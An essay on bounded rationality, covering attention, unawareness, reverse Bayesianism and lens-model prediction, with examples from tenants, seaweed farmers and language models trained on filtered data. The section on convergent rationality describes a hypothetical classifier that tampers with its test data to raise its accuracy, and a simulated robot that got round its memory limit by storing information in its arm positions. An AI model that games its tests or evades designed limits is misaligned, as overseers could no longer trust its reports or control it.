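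If she tests each heater once and both pass, she can be 93.75 per cent sure that at least one works, which is not enough. If she instead tests one heater twice and it passes both times, she can be 90 per cent sure that it works. The untested heater might work even if this one doesn't, so she can be 95 per cent sure that at least one works, and she should rent. Her best plan is therefore to ignore one heater, and it makes no difference which. Two tenants with the same aims and beliefs could test different heaters, reach different decisions, and both be rational.

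### What an agent must know to ignore something

To apply the sparse rule to damp, a tenant has to know how much damp affects a flat and how much flats differ in dampness. The tenant can know that damp varies little in this town without knowing whether a particular flat is damp. So the rule is not circular, even though an agent needs general knowledge about a variable to decide whether to look up its present value.

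The difficulty is how the agent gets that general knowledge. Gabaix suggests that people quickly and unconsciously sense which variables matter and select a few for conscious reasoning. People do seem to have such a sense, but his model assumes that it is accurate. That assumption limits how much an agent can lose by ignoring a variable. The agent ignores one only if b² × variance is no more than *k*, so it loses at most k/2 on average, or 0.25 in the table. Suppose the agent is wrong about the third variable, and its b² × variance is actually 4 rather than 0.25. The agent then loses 2 on average by ignoring it, eight times that limit.

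*Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) drops that assumption. It describes a farmer who starts with beliefs about how likely each variable is to matter and attends only to those that seem worth the effort. If he wrongly dismisses a variable, he does not notice the evidence that would correct him, so he keeps ignoring it. He can lose far more this way than he saves in effort.

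For example, suppose that tracking a variable costs the farmer $10 a harvest, and he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the variable matters. If it does, setting it correctly would add $500 a harvest. Tracking it for one harvest so that he can use the result in the next gives him an expected gain of 0.01 × $490 = $4.90, which is less than the $10 cost. He therefore ignores the variable, and if it does matter, he misses out on $490 a harvest.

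However, he could use what he learned for more than one harvest. If he expected 100 more harvests, tracking the variable once would be worth 0.01 × $490 × 100 = $490. He would be right to ignore it only if he thought the chance that it mattered was below about 0.02 per cent. Hanna and colleagues' model has only two periods, which makes ignoring a variable easier to justify than it would be for someone with a long career ahead.

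### What seaweed farmers did not notice

Hanna and colleagues tested their theory on seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, who had farmed seaweed for 18 years on average. The farmers cut pieces, called pods, from the last harvest and tie them to lines in shallow water. They harvest the crop 35 to 40 days later, so they see many results each year.

The researchers asked 489 farmers about their methods. Nearly all could say how far apart their lines were and what distance between pods was best. But 86 per cent could not say how large their pods were, and 87 per cent would not guess what size was best. Their practice matched their answers, since pod sizes varied much more from farmer to farmer than distances did.

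The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. In one version, 65 farmers cut their pods as usual, and the researchers sorted these into small, medium and large before planting them on separate lines. In the other, 52 farmers planted pods of set weights over a wider range, at distances of 15 and 20 centimetres. Most farmers already had the distance about right: 15 centimetres, close to what they normally used, was better for 80 per cent of those in the second version. Pod size was different:

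| Change in pod size | Median predicted gain in income |
|---|---|
| From the farmer's average to the best of the sizes already in use | 7% |
| From the worst to the best of the sizes already in use | 23% |
| From the farmer's average to the best in the wider range | 38% |

These gains are predictions from the trial harvests, assuming that prices and all other methods stay the same. They may be somewhat too high, because the size that does best in a trial usually does so partly by chance. The 7 per cent is still striking because it comes from sizes the farmers were already planting, so every ordinary harvest had contained the evidence.

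The farmers saw or helped with the planting and weighing in the trials. At the next survey, they had not changed their pod sizes significantly more than a comparison group had. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of results from his own plot and talked it through with him. About two months later, the share reporting a new technique had risen by about 16 percentage points more among farmers in the trials than in the comparison group. Between the two surveys, average pod size rose by about 7 grams among farmers in the trials and fell by about 2 grams in the comparison group.

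The measured change in pod size is the better evidence, because the self-reports did not differ significantly between the two surveys. The average change understates the response, since the researchers advised some farmers to use larger pods and others smaller ones. The farmers did not change the distance between pods, which they had tracked all along.

Other explanations are possible. Farmers may have been unable to see the differences in size, although a typical farmer's pods ranged over 39 grams, about a third of the average weight. They may have struggled with the calculation, although they had got distances right. A more serious problem is that the table gave advice as well as drawing attention to pod size, so farmers may simply have followed the advice. They also knew that a summary was coming, which gave them less reason to study the raw results. The study clearly shows that experienced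 people can overlook a valuable variable for years, but it is less clear how much of the later change came from noticing the variable and how much from following advice.

Unlike the tenant from the desert, who was unaware of damp, the farmers were aware of pod size. They handled pods constantly and could understand a question about them, but they did not think size worth tracking. They may have had reasons for this. Hanna and colleagues suggest that with most crops, the distance between seeds affects the yield but seed size has little effect. Distance is also still visible at harvest, while the original size of a pod is not. The farmers could therefore have chosen the wrong variables to track by generalising sensibly from other crops.

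### Deciding how to decide

A more general objection applies even to an agent with accurate beliefs about what matters. With 20 variables to choose from, there are just over a million (2²⁰) possible selections. If an agent cannot work out the best action, it seems odd to expect it to work out the best way to simplify the problem. If that calculation also takes effort, the agent has to decide how much effort to put into it, and then how much to put into deciding that.

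An example in Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999) shows how this regress starts. Someone can choose between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise holds $200. If all ten digits seem equally likely to her, the box is worth $180 on average. Knowing the digit would raise her expected winnings to $190, since she could take the $100 when the box was empty. She should therefore calculate the digit only if the time it takes is worth less than $10 to her. To find out how long it would take, she has to think about methods for calculating square roots, which also takes time.

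In this case she can stop without much harm, because she knows from the start that better thinking cannot gain her more than $10, however many levels she adds. The seaweed farmers could not rely on such a limit, because they did not know how much income depended on pod size.

Lipman (1991) looked for a fixed point of the regress, meaning a description of the agent's problem that already includes the choice of how to decide, the choice of how to make that choice, and so on, so that adding another level changes nothing. If such a description exists, the idea of a best choice makes sense even for an agent that has to decide how to decide. But its existence doesn't give a limited agent a way to find that choice.

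In his 1999 paper he avoids the problem instead. There the model only represents the agent's preferences, as a utility function does. We can describe a cyclist as solving equations of motion without supposing that she solves any, and it likewise makes no sense to ask how the agent carries out the model's calculations. This is a good defence of the model as a description, but it does not help us decide whether the agent chose its variables well, because such a model could fit a careless selection as easily as a careful one.

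In *Complexity Aversion*, Gu and Chan (2024) describe an investor whose choices are ambiguous in this way. One plan pays 1, 3 or 4 in three equally likely states of the economy, and another pays 2 in each. The first pays more on average, but she chooses the second. When she learns that the middle state has occurred, she prefers the first, which now pays 3. We can represent her as someone who counts each distinction she has to keep in mind against a plan, and who has fewer to keep in mind once she learns the state. But an investor who strongly dislikes the risk of getting only 1 would make the same choices even if she didn't mind keeping track of distinctions.

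Gabaix reduces the regress to a single step. His agent sets its attention in advance, as a policy for many decisions, and uses a simple approximation to estimate how much it will lose through inattention. If the variables are independent, it can consider each one separately, so 20 variables need only 20 short calculations. This makes the selection feasible, but the agent must still start with accurate figures.

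Finding the best selection is often much harder than this. Soloviev and Halpern count the branches an agent would have to examine to plan its tests perfectly by working backwards from every possible outcome. With *n* variables and *k* tests there are

3 × 2ⁿ × (2n)ᵏ

This is 192 for the two heaters and two tests, and about 3 × 10¹⁶ for ten variables and ten tests. But they also prove that if any plan has a positive expected payoff, so does choosing each test at random, as long as the agent makes the best decision from the results. The tenant with two heaters would test the same one twice half the time, so she would get half the payoff of the best plan. An agent can therefore gain from its attention without planning it.

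Someone else can also make the selection. Hanna and colleagues cite a study of a 19-item safety checklist in eight hospitals. After its introduction, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and complications from 11 to 7 per cent, though other changes may have contributed because the study was a before-and-after comparison. For one item, surgeons make sure that everyone in the team has given their name and role, which a surgeon absorbed in medical details might not think important. A surgeon who follows a good checklist doesn't have to work out which items belong on it.

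### The frame problem

Philosophers and cognitive scientists ask a similar question about belief. In *Framing the web*, Stephens (2014) describes the frame problem as the question of where to stop considering evidence before accepting or rejecting a belief. Almost any fact might be relevant to almost any question, so deciding which evidence to consider leads to the same regress as deciding how to decide. An agent that examined every fact to set aside the irrelevant ones would never finish, and would already have done the work it was trying to avoid.

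People do manage to stop, so Stephens asks what kind of mind would make that possible. He answers that much of our thinking takes place in modules, specialised mechanisms that can use only a limited range of information. A module doesn't have to judge whether most facts are relevant, because it has no access to them. Simple rules then guide the search through what remains. Stephens accepts that such a mind will make systematic errors, and that some of its false beliefs and inconsistencies will be impossible to correct. He concludes that we should expect less of rationality than philosophers usually do.

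The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who developed the modern theory of modules, doubted that modules could explain this kind of reasoning. They suit tasks such as vision, where the kind of useful information is known. But revising a belief may depend on information from anywhere, as when the price of a drug affects whether an operation is worth doing. Stephens replies that modules can work together and that a good approximation is enough. However, a mind with many simple rules must still select one for each task, which could raise the frame problem again. If the structure of the mind makes that selection automatically, the regress ends, but not because the agent has reasoned well about relevance.

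### Fault and bad luck

These theories of attention place the line between poor reasoning and misfortune differently:

| Theory | Fault of reasoning | Bad luck |
|---|---|---|
| Rational inattention | paying more for information than it is worth, or misusing what one has learned | a cheap inspection misses the damp |
| Sparse attention (Gabaix) | ignoring a variable when b² × variance is greater than *k* | an ignored variable happens to be far from its usual value |
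| Learning through noticing (Hanna and colleagues) | ignoring a variable that seems worth tracking by one's own beliefs | having started with a false belief about what matters |

The seaweed farmers were at fault by the sparse rule, because pod size mattered far too much to ignore, but in the model of Hanna and colleagues they may have reasoned perfectly from a mistaken starting point. That model requires only that a farmer's attention fit his beliefs, so it is a standard of coherence. If rationality also requires responding to evidence, whether the farmers were rational depends on whether their evidence included the link between pod size and yield. They had seen the pods and the harvests but had never compared them.

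The most plausible criticism of the farmers is that they didn't check whether pod size matters. A farmer who expects many more harvests can reasonably take the time to weigh some pods once, even if he doubts that it will make a difference. He would be more clearly at fault if someone had told him that size might matter and he still refused to look. But the same reasoning applies to checking the tide, the time of day, and how tightly he ties each pod, and he cannot check everything at once.

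The tenant from the desert can't use any of the three theories to decide what to do about damp, because each theory starts from variables that the agent can already ask about.

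## Whether the limits of a domain hold as the agent learns

Once a neighbour in the port mentions damp, the tenant from the desert can ask about it. The tenant then has to fit damp into beliefs that never allowed for it, and may wonder whether signing the lease was a mistake.

### Making room for a new possibility

To describe this change, we need a model in which an agent can be unaware of something. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) showed in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that, under their four assumptions, no agent can be unaware of anything in the usual model, which has a single set of possible states.

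Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, rejects the use of necessitation, the assumption that an agent always knows that some state obtains, arguing that an unaware agent violates it. This seems reasonable, since someone without the concept of a lawsuit may not even know that a lawsuit will either come or not come. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that the usual model may fail for only one of them.

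*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) instead changes the model to use several sets of states, each with its own vocabulary. In the sale of the firm, the buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit, so the buyer's set has two states, innovation and no innovation. A fully aware observer's set has four. When someone tells the buyer about the lawsuit, the buyer moves from the smaller set to the larger one.

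### Keeping the old odds

The agent still has to assign probabilities to the larger set of possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the probabilities of possibilities the agent had already considered should keep the same ratios to one another.

Suppose the tenant's new flat is cold. The tenant gives a probability of 0.6 to a faulty boiler and 0.4 to an open window. The neighbour then explains that damp walls can make a flat cold, and the tenant gives this a probability of 0.2. The boiler and the window share the remaining 0.8 in the same ratio as before, so they get 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. In general, if the new possibility takes a probability of *d*, each old possibility *A* gets

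P_new(A) = (1 − d) × P_old(A)

This is called "reverse Bayesianism" because it runs Bayes' rule backwards. When evidence rules out a possibility, Bayes' rule scales up the probabilities of the others and keeps their ratios. If a survey later finds that the walls are dry, the probability of the boiler returns to 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and that of the window to 0.4.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences, as Savage derived probabilities. They assume, among other things, that when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, its preferences between bets that depend only on the old ones stay the same. Before hearing of damp, the tenant would have paid 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the boiler is faulty. If the seller now promises a refund if the cause turns out to be damp, 60 cents is still a fair price.

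The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. A tenant who gives damp a probability of 0.02 and one who gives it 0.9 can both follow the rule, although they will respond to the cold very differently.

### When the old odds should change

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that rationality does not always require an agent to keep the old ratios. In one of their cases, your partner tells you she will be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house that evening. You conclude that they are having an affair, because an ordinary friendship would not explain the lie. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. Friends would do this, and it explains the lie, so an affair becomes less likely relative to a friendship.

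In another case, a cinema-goer knows that tonight's film is either a thriller or a comedy, and that it is in a language she speaks badly. It then occurs to her that her enjoyment will depend on how difficult the language is. She already knew that the cinema's owner prefers simple films, and she associates simple language with thrillers. To use invented figures, suppose she had thought the two genres equally likely, 80 per cent of thrillers and 40 per cent of comedies are easy to follow, and the owner shows only easy films. The odds of a thriller then rise from 1:1 to 0.8:0.4, or 2:1.

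A defender of the rule can split the agent's reasoning into two steps. When she first thinks of difficulty, the odds stay at 1:1. She then applies what she knows about the owner, and ordinary updating takes the odds to 2:1. This preserves the rule but makes it less useful, since she receives no new information about the owner and has no reason to hold odds of 1:1 before moving to 2:1. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule is attractive under its advocates' assumptions, but they think that growing awareness makes the boundary between an agent's old commitments and its new ones less clear.

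Anna Mahtani raised a different problem, also in 2021. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. Suppose you think it equally likely to be either of them. It then occurs to you that there may be another tenant, and you give this person a probability of 0.2 of being the singer. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had the same probability before, but they no longer do, so the result depends on which of them the rule applies to:

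| Who is singing | Before | Keeping the ratio of landlord to Bob | Keeping the ratio of landlord to tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant | not considered | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

You could keep both ratios only by giving the other tenant a probability of 0. Mahtani argues that applying the rule only to specific claims, such as the one about Bob, doesn't fix this, because no plausible restriction gives the right results. She argues that we have to consider the attitudes people already have towards propositions they are unaware of.

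The rule still seems a sensible default when the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare. Damp walls probably have no bearing on whether the boiler or the window is to blame. But if the tenant realised that a flatmate opens windows to dry the walls, keeping the odds at 0.6 to 0.4 would be a mistake.

### Endorsing earlier choices

An agent whose awareness has grown can also reassess its earlier choices. Grant and Quiggin call the agent's picture of the world sequentially consistent if the agent would still judge that those choices were the best, ignoring any information that arrived after it made them.

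Suppose the tenant signs a lease in October. In December the tenant may gain information, by finding mould on the bedroom wall, or awareness, by learning that flats near a harbour can be damp. To apply Grant and Quiggin's test, the tenant ignores the mould and asks whether the flat would have been the best choice in October for someone who knew that flats could be damp. A tenant with asthma who compared only rent and commute may well conclude that it was not. By contrast, a surgeon who first hears of bonds will still endorse the operations she has performed.

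Grant and Quiggin prove that an agent will pass this test if its awareness grows in stages, it never forgets what it has considered, and the conditions for separability hold between the old matters and the new ones at every stage. The agent can then keep its old plan and add decisions about whatever it has just discovered.

In their model, discoveries divide the old possibilities and take no probability from them. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 might become aware of gales and give them 0.3. If the two are independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

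| | Gale | No gale |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| No rain | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Rain still has a total probability of 0.6, but the boiler and the window both lost probability because damp could also explain the cold.

An agent that fails the test was not necessarily irrational. The tenant may regret the lease in December and still have chosen reasonably in October, because the regret comes from a question the tenant could not have asked then.

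### Allowing for surprises

An agent can act on the suspicion that it is missing something, even if it can't say what. Karni and Vierø (2014) model an agent that has a belief about how likely it is to discover an unknown consequence, and that assigns a utility to consequences it can't describe and that may not exist.

Someone who has rented ten flats, and met with something wholly unforeseen in two of them, might expect an unpleasant surprise from the next flat with a probability of about 0.2. Suppose a year's lease is worth 7 to them without a surprise and 2 with one. A monthly lease costs more, so it is worth only 6.5 without a surprise, but it is worth 5 with one because they can leave. The expected utilities are

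- year's lease: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.0
- monthly lease: 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.2

They should take the monthly lease, which is the right choice whenever they put the probability of a surprise above 1 in 7. They don't need to know whether the surprise will be damp, noise or something they have no word for.

This reasoning favours options that the agent can reverse. It does not help the agent choose between two flats that are equally open to surprise, because it lowers the value of both by the same amount. The figures also come from past surprises, which may be a poor guide to the next one, particularly in an unfamiliar town.

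Rules of thumb have an advantage here. Grant and Quiggin point out that they can take loose account of many considerations, whereas a formal calculation must leave most of them out because it needs a probability for each. For example, a tenant who never signs a long lease in an unfamiliar town has some protection against damp, even if the tenant has never heard of it.

Caution can also lead an agent to stay with its present option. Drechsler derives this tendency, called status quo bias, from the assumptions that people dislike acts whose consequences they cannot determine and that the status quo is free of such uncertainty. The second assumption is often false. A tenant's present home may have a hidden leak, and Indonesian seaweed farmers kept using pod sizes that reduced their income at every harvest.

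### Convergent rationality

The tenant learned of damp from a neighbour, but an agent might also outgrow its limits without help, by becoming more capable. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger asks whether agents that become more intelligent also tend to become more rational. By "rational" he means, roughly, choosing whatever actions best promote one's goals.

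Krueger's example is a program that learns to classify cases as accurately as it can. Suppose it has to judge from photographs whether eggs are good or rotten, that 1 egg in 20 is rotten, and that the shells give no clue. Its best strategy is to answer "good" every time, which is right 95 per cent of the time. If it could replace the rotten eggs in the test with good ones, it would be right every time, and an agent that cared only about accuracy would replace them. In his experience, ordinary learning programs do not seem to pursue such solutions even when they can.

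We could describe such a program as ignorant of the option, indifferent to it, or irrational for overlooking it. If a strong version of convergent rationality is true, a program with enough capacity, under enough pressure to improve, would eventually tamper with the test. Krueger suspects this is wrong. He thinks imperfect agents will sometimes try to become more rational, but there may be limits they cannot cross by improving themselves. He compares this with counting, where someone who keeps adding 1 to a finite number never reaches ω, the first infinite number, and can get to ω + 1 only by starting from ω.

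A commenter on the post argued that an agent able to examine its own reasoning will tend to remove its faults. The commenter imagined an agent that is perfectly rational except that it is certain that 51 is prime. No evidence can change its mind, because under Bayes' rule a probability of 1 always stays at 1:

P(prime | evidence) = (1 × a) ÷ (1 × a + 0 × b) = 1

Here *a* is the probability of the evidence if 51 is prime, *b* is its probability if 51 is not prime, and *a* is above 0. Suppose the agent designs a successor. The agent sees no reason to build in its belief about 51, since it expects any competent agent to reach the same belief on its own. The successor does the arithmetic and finds that 51 = 3 × 17.

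The error disappears although the agent never noticed it. This depends on the agent not checking its successor's arithmetic. If it did, it would mistake the right answer for an error and might try to fix it. The commenter also acknowledged that the agent in the example is almost fully rational, with one small error added, and that less tidy agents, such as people, may behave differently.

Agents can sometimes get round a limit without reasoning better. Another commenter recalled a simulated robot that periodically lost its memory and stored information in the position of its arms. If the report is accurate, the designers' restriction on memory failed because the robot could keep information outside its memory.

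On the other side, Krueger argues that rationality looks largely like a design choice. A designer can make an agent short-sighted, or give it a fixed and mistaken picture of its surroundings. He finds it a weak argument that evolution would favour rational agents, since thinking takes resources and people are still highly irrational. One commenter said the thesis applies only to agents built to pursue goals, and so not to Google Maps. Krueger replied that even an agent with goals might stay limited if its designer restricted the hypotheses it could consider.

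Commenters also disagreed about who has the burden of proof. One thought that even a 1 per cent chance that the convergent rationality thesis is true should affect how people build AI systems. But they accepted that there must be some specific reason for concern, since nobody needed to rule out convergent rationality before testing an atomic bomb.

The example of 51 makes the thesis more plausible for faults of reasoning than for gaps in awareness. The successor could correct the error because it already had what it needed to do the arithmetic. A successor to the tenant from the desert would reason no better about damp until it encountered evidence of damp. And the seaweed farmers overlooked pod size even though they had the evidence.

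### Models trained without a subject

To test whether general learning fills such gaps, researchers have removed a subject from the text used to train language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One model learned from all the text, and four learned from versions without documents on a specialised scientific subject. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. All the models trained on the same total amount of text.

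The researchers tested the model's knowledge of the subject with multiple-choice questions. In one format the model saw all four answers together, and in the other it rated each answer separately. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Average score | Trained on all the text | Trained without the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, answers seen together | 43.0% | 34.0–36.8% |
| Subject, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4–26.8% |
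| Subject, both formats | 39.7% | 29.9–31.0% |
| Four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5–57.9% |

Filtering removed about three fifths to two thirds of the full model's advantage over guessing. The remaining advantage may partly reflect skill at taking tests. In the original set of questions, always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, and the researchers had to discard questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. The full model was only moderately good at the subject, so the experiment gives little evidence of how a much stronger model would do.

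Filtering did not reduce the models' other abilities overall. The general tests covered academic subjects, everyday physical reasoning, and predicting how a passage continues. Some filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered model and some slightly worse, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The filtered models could also use the missing facts when given them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer. This fits the description of an agent that lacks knowledge of a domain but can still reason about it. It was an easy test, though, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the passage.

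Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from models' training data. The result was roughly the opposite of a surgeon who knows only medicine. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did as well as unfiltered models on subjects far from medicine, though some did slightly worse in biology. Some of their answers to health questions were fluent but false, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

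The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, whereas it should have shrunk if general ability made up for missing knowledge. With the most thorough filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This suggests that an agent can become much more capable in general while still lacking knowledge in one domain. It does not refute convergent rationality, because these models could not look for the text they lacked.

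A simple classifier could tell medical words from others using the filtered models' internal activity, almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model. It did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford then trained the models to decline health questions. The most thoroughly filtered model declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. An agent may therefore be able to learn which questions lie outside its domain without understanding much about how those questions differ from one another.

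Some gaps partly close without training on the missing cases. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on games in which neither player ever gave check. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for fully trained models.

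The models without checks were worse at telling which replies were legal. The researchers compared pairs of positions with the same two moves, where the legal move in one position was illegal in the other. The smallest model without checks ranked the legal move higher both times in 65 per cent of pairs and the largest in 78 per cent, against 93 to 97 per cent for fully trained models. A model can learn a good deal about check from the rest of chess, because pieces attack a king the same way they attack any other piece, but it can't work out the dose of a drug from history books in this way. Marosi and Antal also found that as a model improves, it falls further behind a fully trained one on the missing skill, but needs less material to learn that skill later.

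## Whether the agent's behaviour can be predicted

An observer who knew that the chess models had never encountered a check could predict where they would make mistakes. It is harder to predict which move a model will make, or which flat a tenant will rent.

In the simplest case, an observer knows which variables a tenant considers, how much weight each one has and what rule the tenant follows, and none of these change. The observer can then predict which flat the tenant will choose. If the tenant compares flats only on rent and commute, the observer can add up the same scores and ignore damp, because the tenant ignores it too. An agent that considers few variables can therefore be easier to predict than a fully informed one, even if it chooses worse.

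Three things commonly spoil such predictions:

- Random variation: if the tenant's score for each flat varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1, the tenant will pick the better of two flats 74 per cent of the time when their usual scores are 0.9 apart, but only 53 per cent of the time when they are 0.1 apart.
- Shifting attention: during a train strike, the tenant may think only about the commute.
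- Hidden variables: the tenant may want to live near a sister whom the observer has never heard of.

All of these can look like random variation to the observer, but offering the same choice again helps to tell them apart. A tenant who wants to live near a sister will give the same answer each time, while a tenant whose scores vary at random may not. Shifting attention also changes the answer, but the changes follow something the observer may be able to spot, such as strikes.

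### The lens model

Psychologists who study prediction often use the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. A judge estimates something they cannot observe directly, called the criterion, from cues that they can observe. The model treats the criterion and the judgement as two separate weighted sums of the same cues, each with something left over. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, use an equation that connects the two sides:

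r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Each symbol stands for a correlation:

- Achievement (r_a) is the correlation between the judgements and the criterion.
- Environmental predictability (R_e) is the correlation between the criterion and the weighted sum of cues that best fits it.
- Consistency (R_s) is the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum of cues that best fits them.
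- Matching (G) is the correlation between the two weighted sums.
- The last term, C, is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained.

Suppose a surgeon estimates how long patients will take to recover from their age and from how much blood they lost. The two cues are unrelated, and we measure everything in standard units. Recovery time depends on age with a weight of 0.48 and on blood loss with a weight of 0.64, so environmental predictability is √(0.48² + 0.64²) = 0.8. The surgeon's estimates respond to age with a weight of 0.72 and to blood loss with a weight of 0.54, so her consistency is √(0.72² + 0.54²) = 0.9. Matching is

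(0.48 × 0.72 + 0.64 × 0.54) / (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.96

If C is 0, her achievement is 0.96 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.69. The table compares her with a surgeon who never considers blood loss.

| Cues considered | Matching | Environmental predictability | Consistency | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and blood loss | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Age only | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.43 |

The second surgeon's estimates are much less accurate but no harder to predict. Predicting a judge requires the judge to be consistent, whereas accuracy also depends on matching and on the environment.

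The last term matters when the judge knows something the researcher does not. The first surgeon may notice that patients who live alone recover more slowly, although nobody has recorded who lives alone. Her estimates would then look less consistent than they are, but C would be positive. If C were 0.3 and the other figures stayed the same, her achievement would rise by 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.44, or about 0.08.

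The equation helps researchers find out why judgements fail. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, describe a study by Hillel Einhorn in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. Researchers cannot tell from that correlation alone whether the slides held little information (which would lower R_e), whether the pathologists relied on the wrong features (which would lower G), or whether they used the right features erratically (which would lower R_s).

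### How well a weighted sum reproduces judgements

Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. The averages were 0.55 for achievement, 0.81 for matching, 0.79 for environmental predictability and 0.80 for consistency. A consistency of 0.80 means a weighted sum of cues accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in a typical judge's answers. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and again describes achievement as fairly high.

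This overstates how well an observer could predict new judgements, because researchers usually choose the weights to fit the same judgements they are trying to explain. If someone answered at random on 50 cases with ten cues each, the best-fitting weighted sum of the cues would still account for about 10/49, or 20 per cent, of the variation, giving an apparent consistency of 0.45.

Predicting new cases is a stricter test. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a study in which 16 insurance managers assessed job applicants from files containing 66 pieces of information. When the researchers held back some cases to test their equations, consistency ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 across the managers, so the equations accounted for 20 to 49 per cent of the variation in their judgements. Averaging the managers' judgements raised consistency to 0.74. A group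 can be easier to predict than any of its members because their random variations partly cancel out.

No equation could predict individual judges perfectly, because they sometimes judge the same case differently a second time. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.78 between professionals' first and second judgements of the same cases. Random variation then makes up about 22 per cent of the total variation in judgements, so even a perfect model could account for only 78 per cent. A weighted sum that accounts for 64 per cent therefore covers about four fifths of the predictable variation. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different studies, and the 64 per cent is probably too high for new cases.

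Weighted sums seem to miss some of what judges know. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices. It also averaged 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when researchers supplied them. Experts may use information that researchers leave out, or combine cues in ways that a simple sum cannot represent.

Judges can also be more predictable in some environments than in others. In field studies, judges' consistency correlated at 0.52 with the predictability of the environment, but laboratory studies showed no such relationship. The weak cues that make long-term forecasts inaccurate may therefore also make the forecaster hard to predict.

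### When a model of a judge does better than the judge

A weighted sum fitted to someone's judgements can be more accurate than the person. It applies the same weights every time, so R_s rises to 1 and its accuracy is G × R_e. For the surgeon who uses both cues, the model's accuracy is 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.77, compared with 0.69 for her own estimates. Across Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks, average accuracy was 0.64 for the models and 0.55 for the people.

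Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, worked out when a model of a person's judgements should be more accurate than the person, and tested this on 29 clinicians who had used personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. On average, the clinicians' judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses, and the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.31. The gain was small, and the models were built from the clinicians' judgements without using the diagnoses.

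Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that models of judges were more accurate than the judges overall, but the results varied between studies. In one study, clinical experts who estimated people's IQs from an inkblot test were more accurate than the models of them, by 0.14 to 0.17. Under the lens model equation, this can happen only if C is positive, so the experts must have got something right that the weighted sums missed.

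The exact weights in a linear model often make little difference to how well it predicts. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reported that even sums with random weights predicted better than real judges, provided that each cue counted in the right direction. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a graduate admissions committee whose ratings accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in how lecturers later rated the students. An equally weighted sum of the students' grades, their test scores and the quality of their previous university accounted for 23 per cent.

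Rough weights work because different weighted sums of the same variables tend to rise and fall together. Suppose an agent gives three variables weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the correlation between the agent's scores and those of an observer who gets the weights wrong.

| Observer's weights | Variables unrelated | Variables correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all three | 0.94 | 0.98 |
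| Equal weight on the second and third, none on the first | 0.57 | 0.87 |

If an observer knows which variables an agent considers, guessing their weights does little harm to the observer's predictions. Leaving out the agent's most important variable does much more harm, though less when the variables are correlated, because the other two then carry some of the missing information. The correlation also makes the omission harder to detect.

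### Predicting well from the wrong variables

Suppose that in one city the flats with the shortest commutes are always the quietest. A tenant who cares only about the commute will make the same choices as one who cares only about street noise. An observer cannot tell which tenant is which from their choices in that city, no matter how many the observer records.

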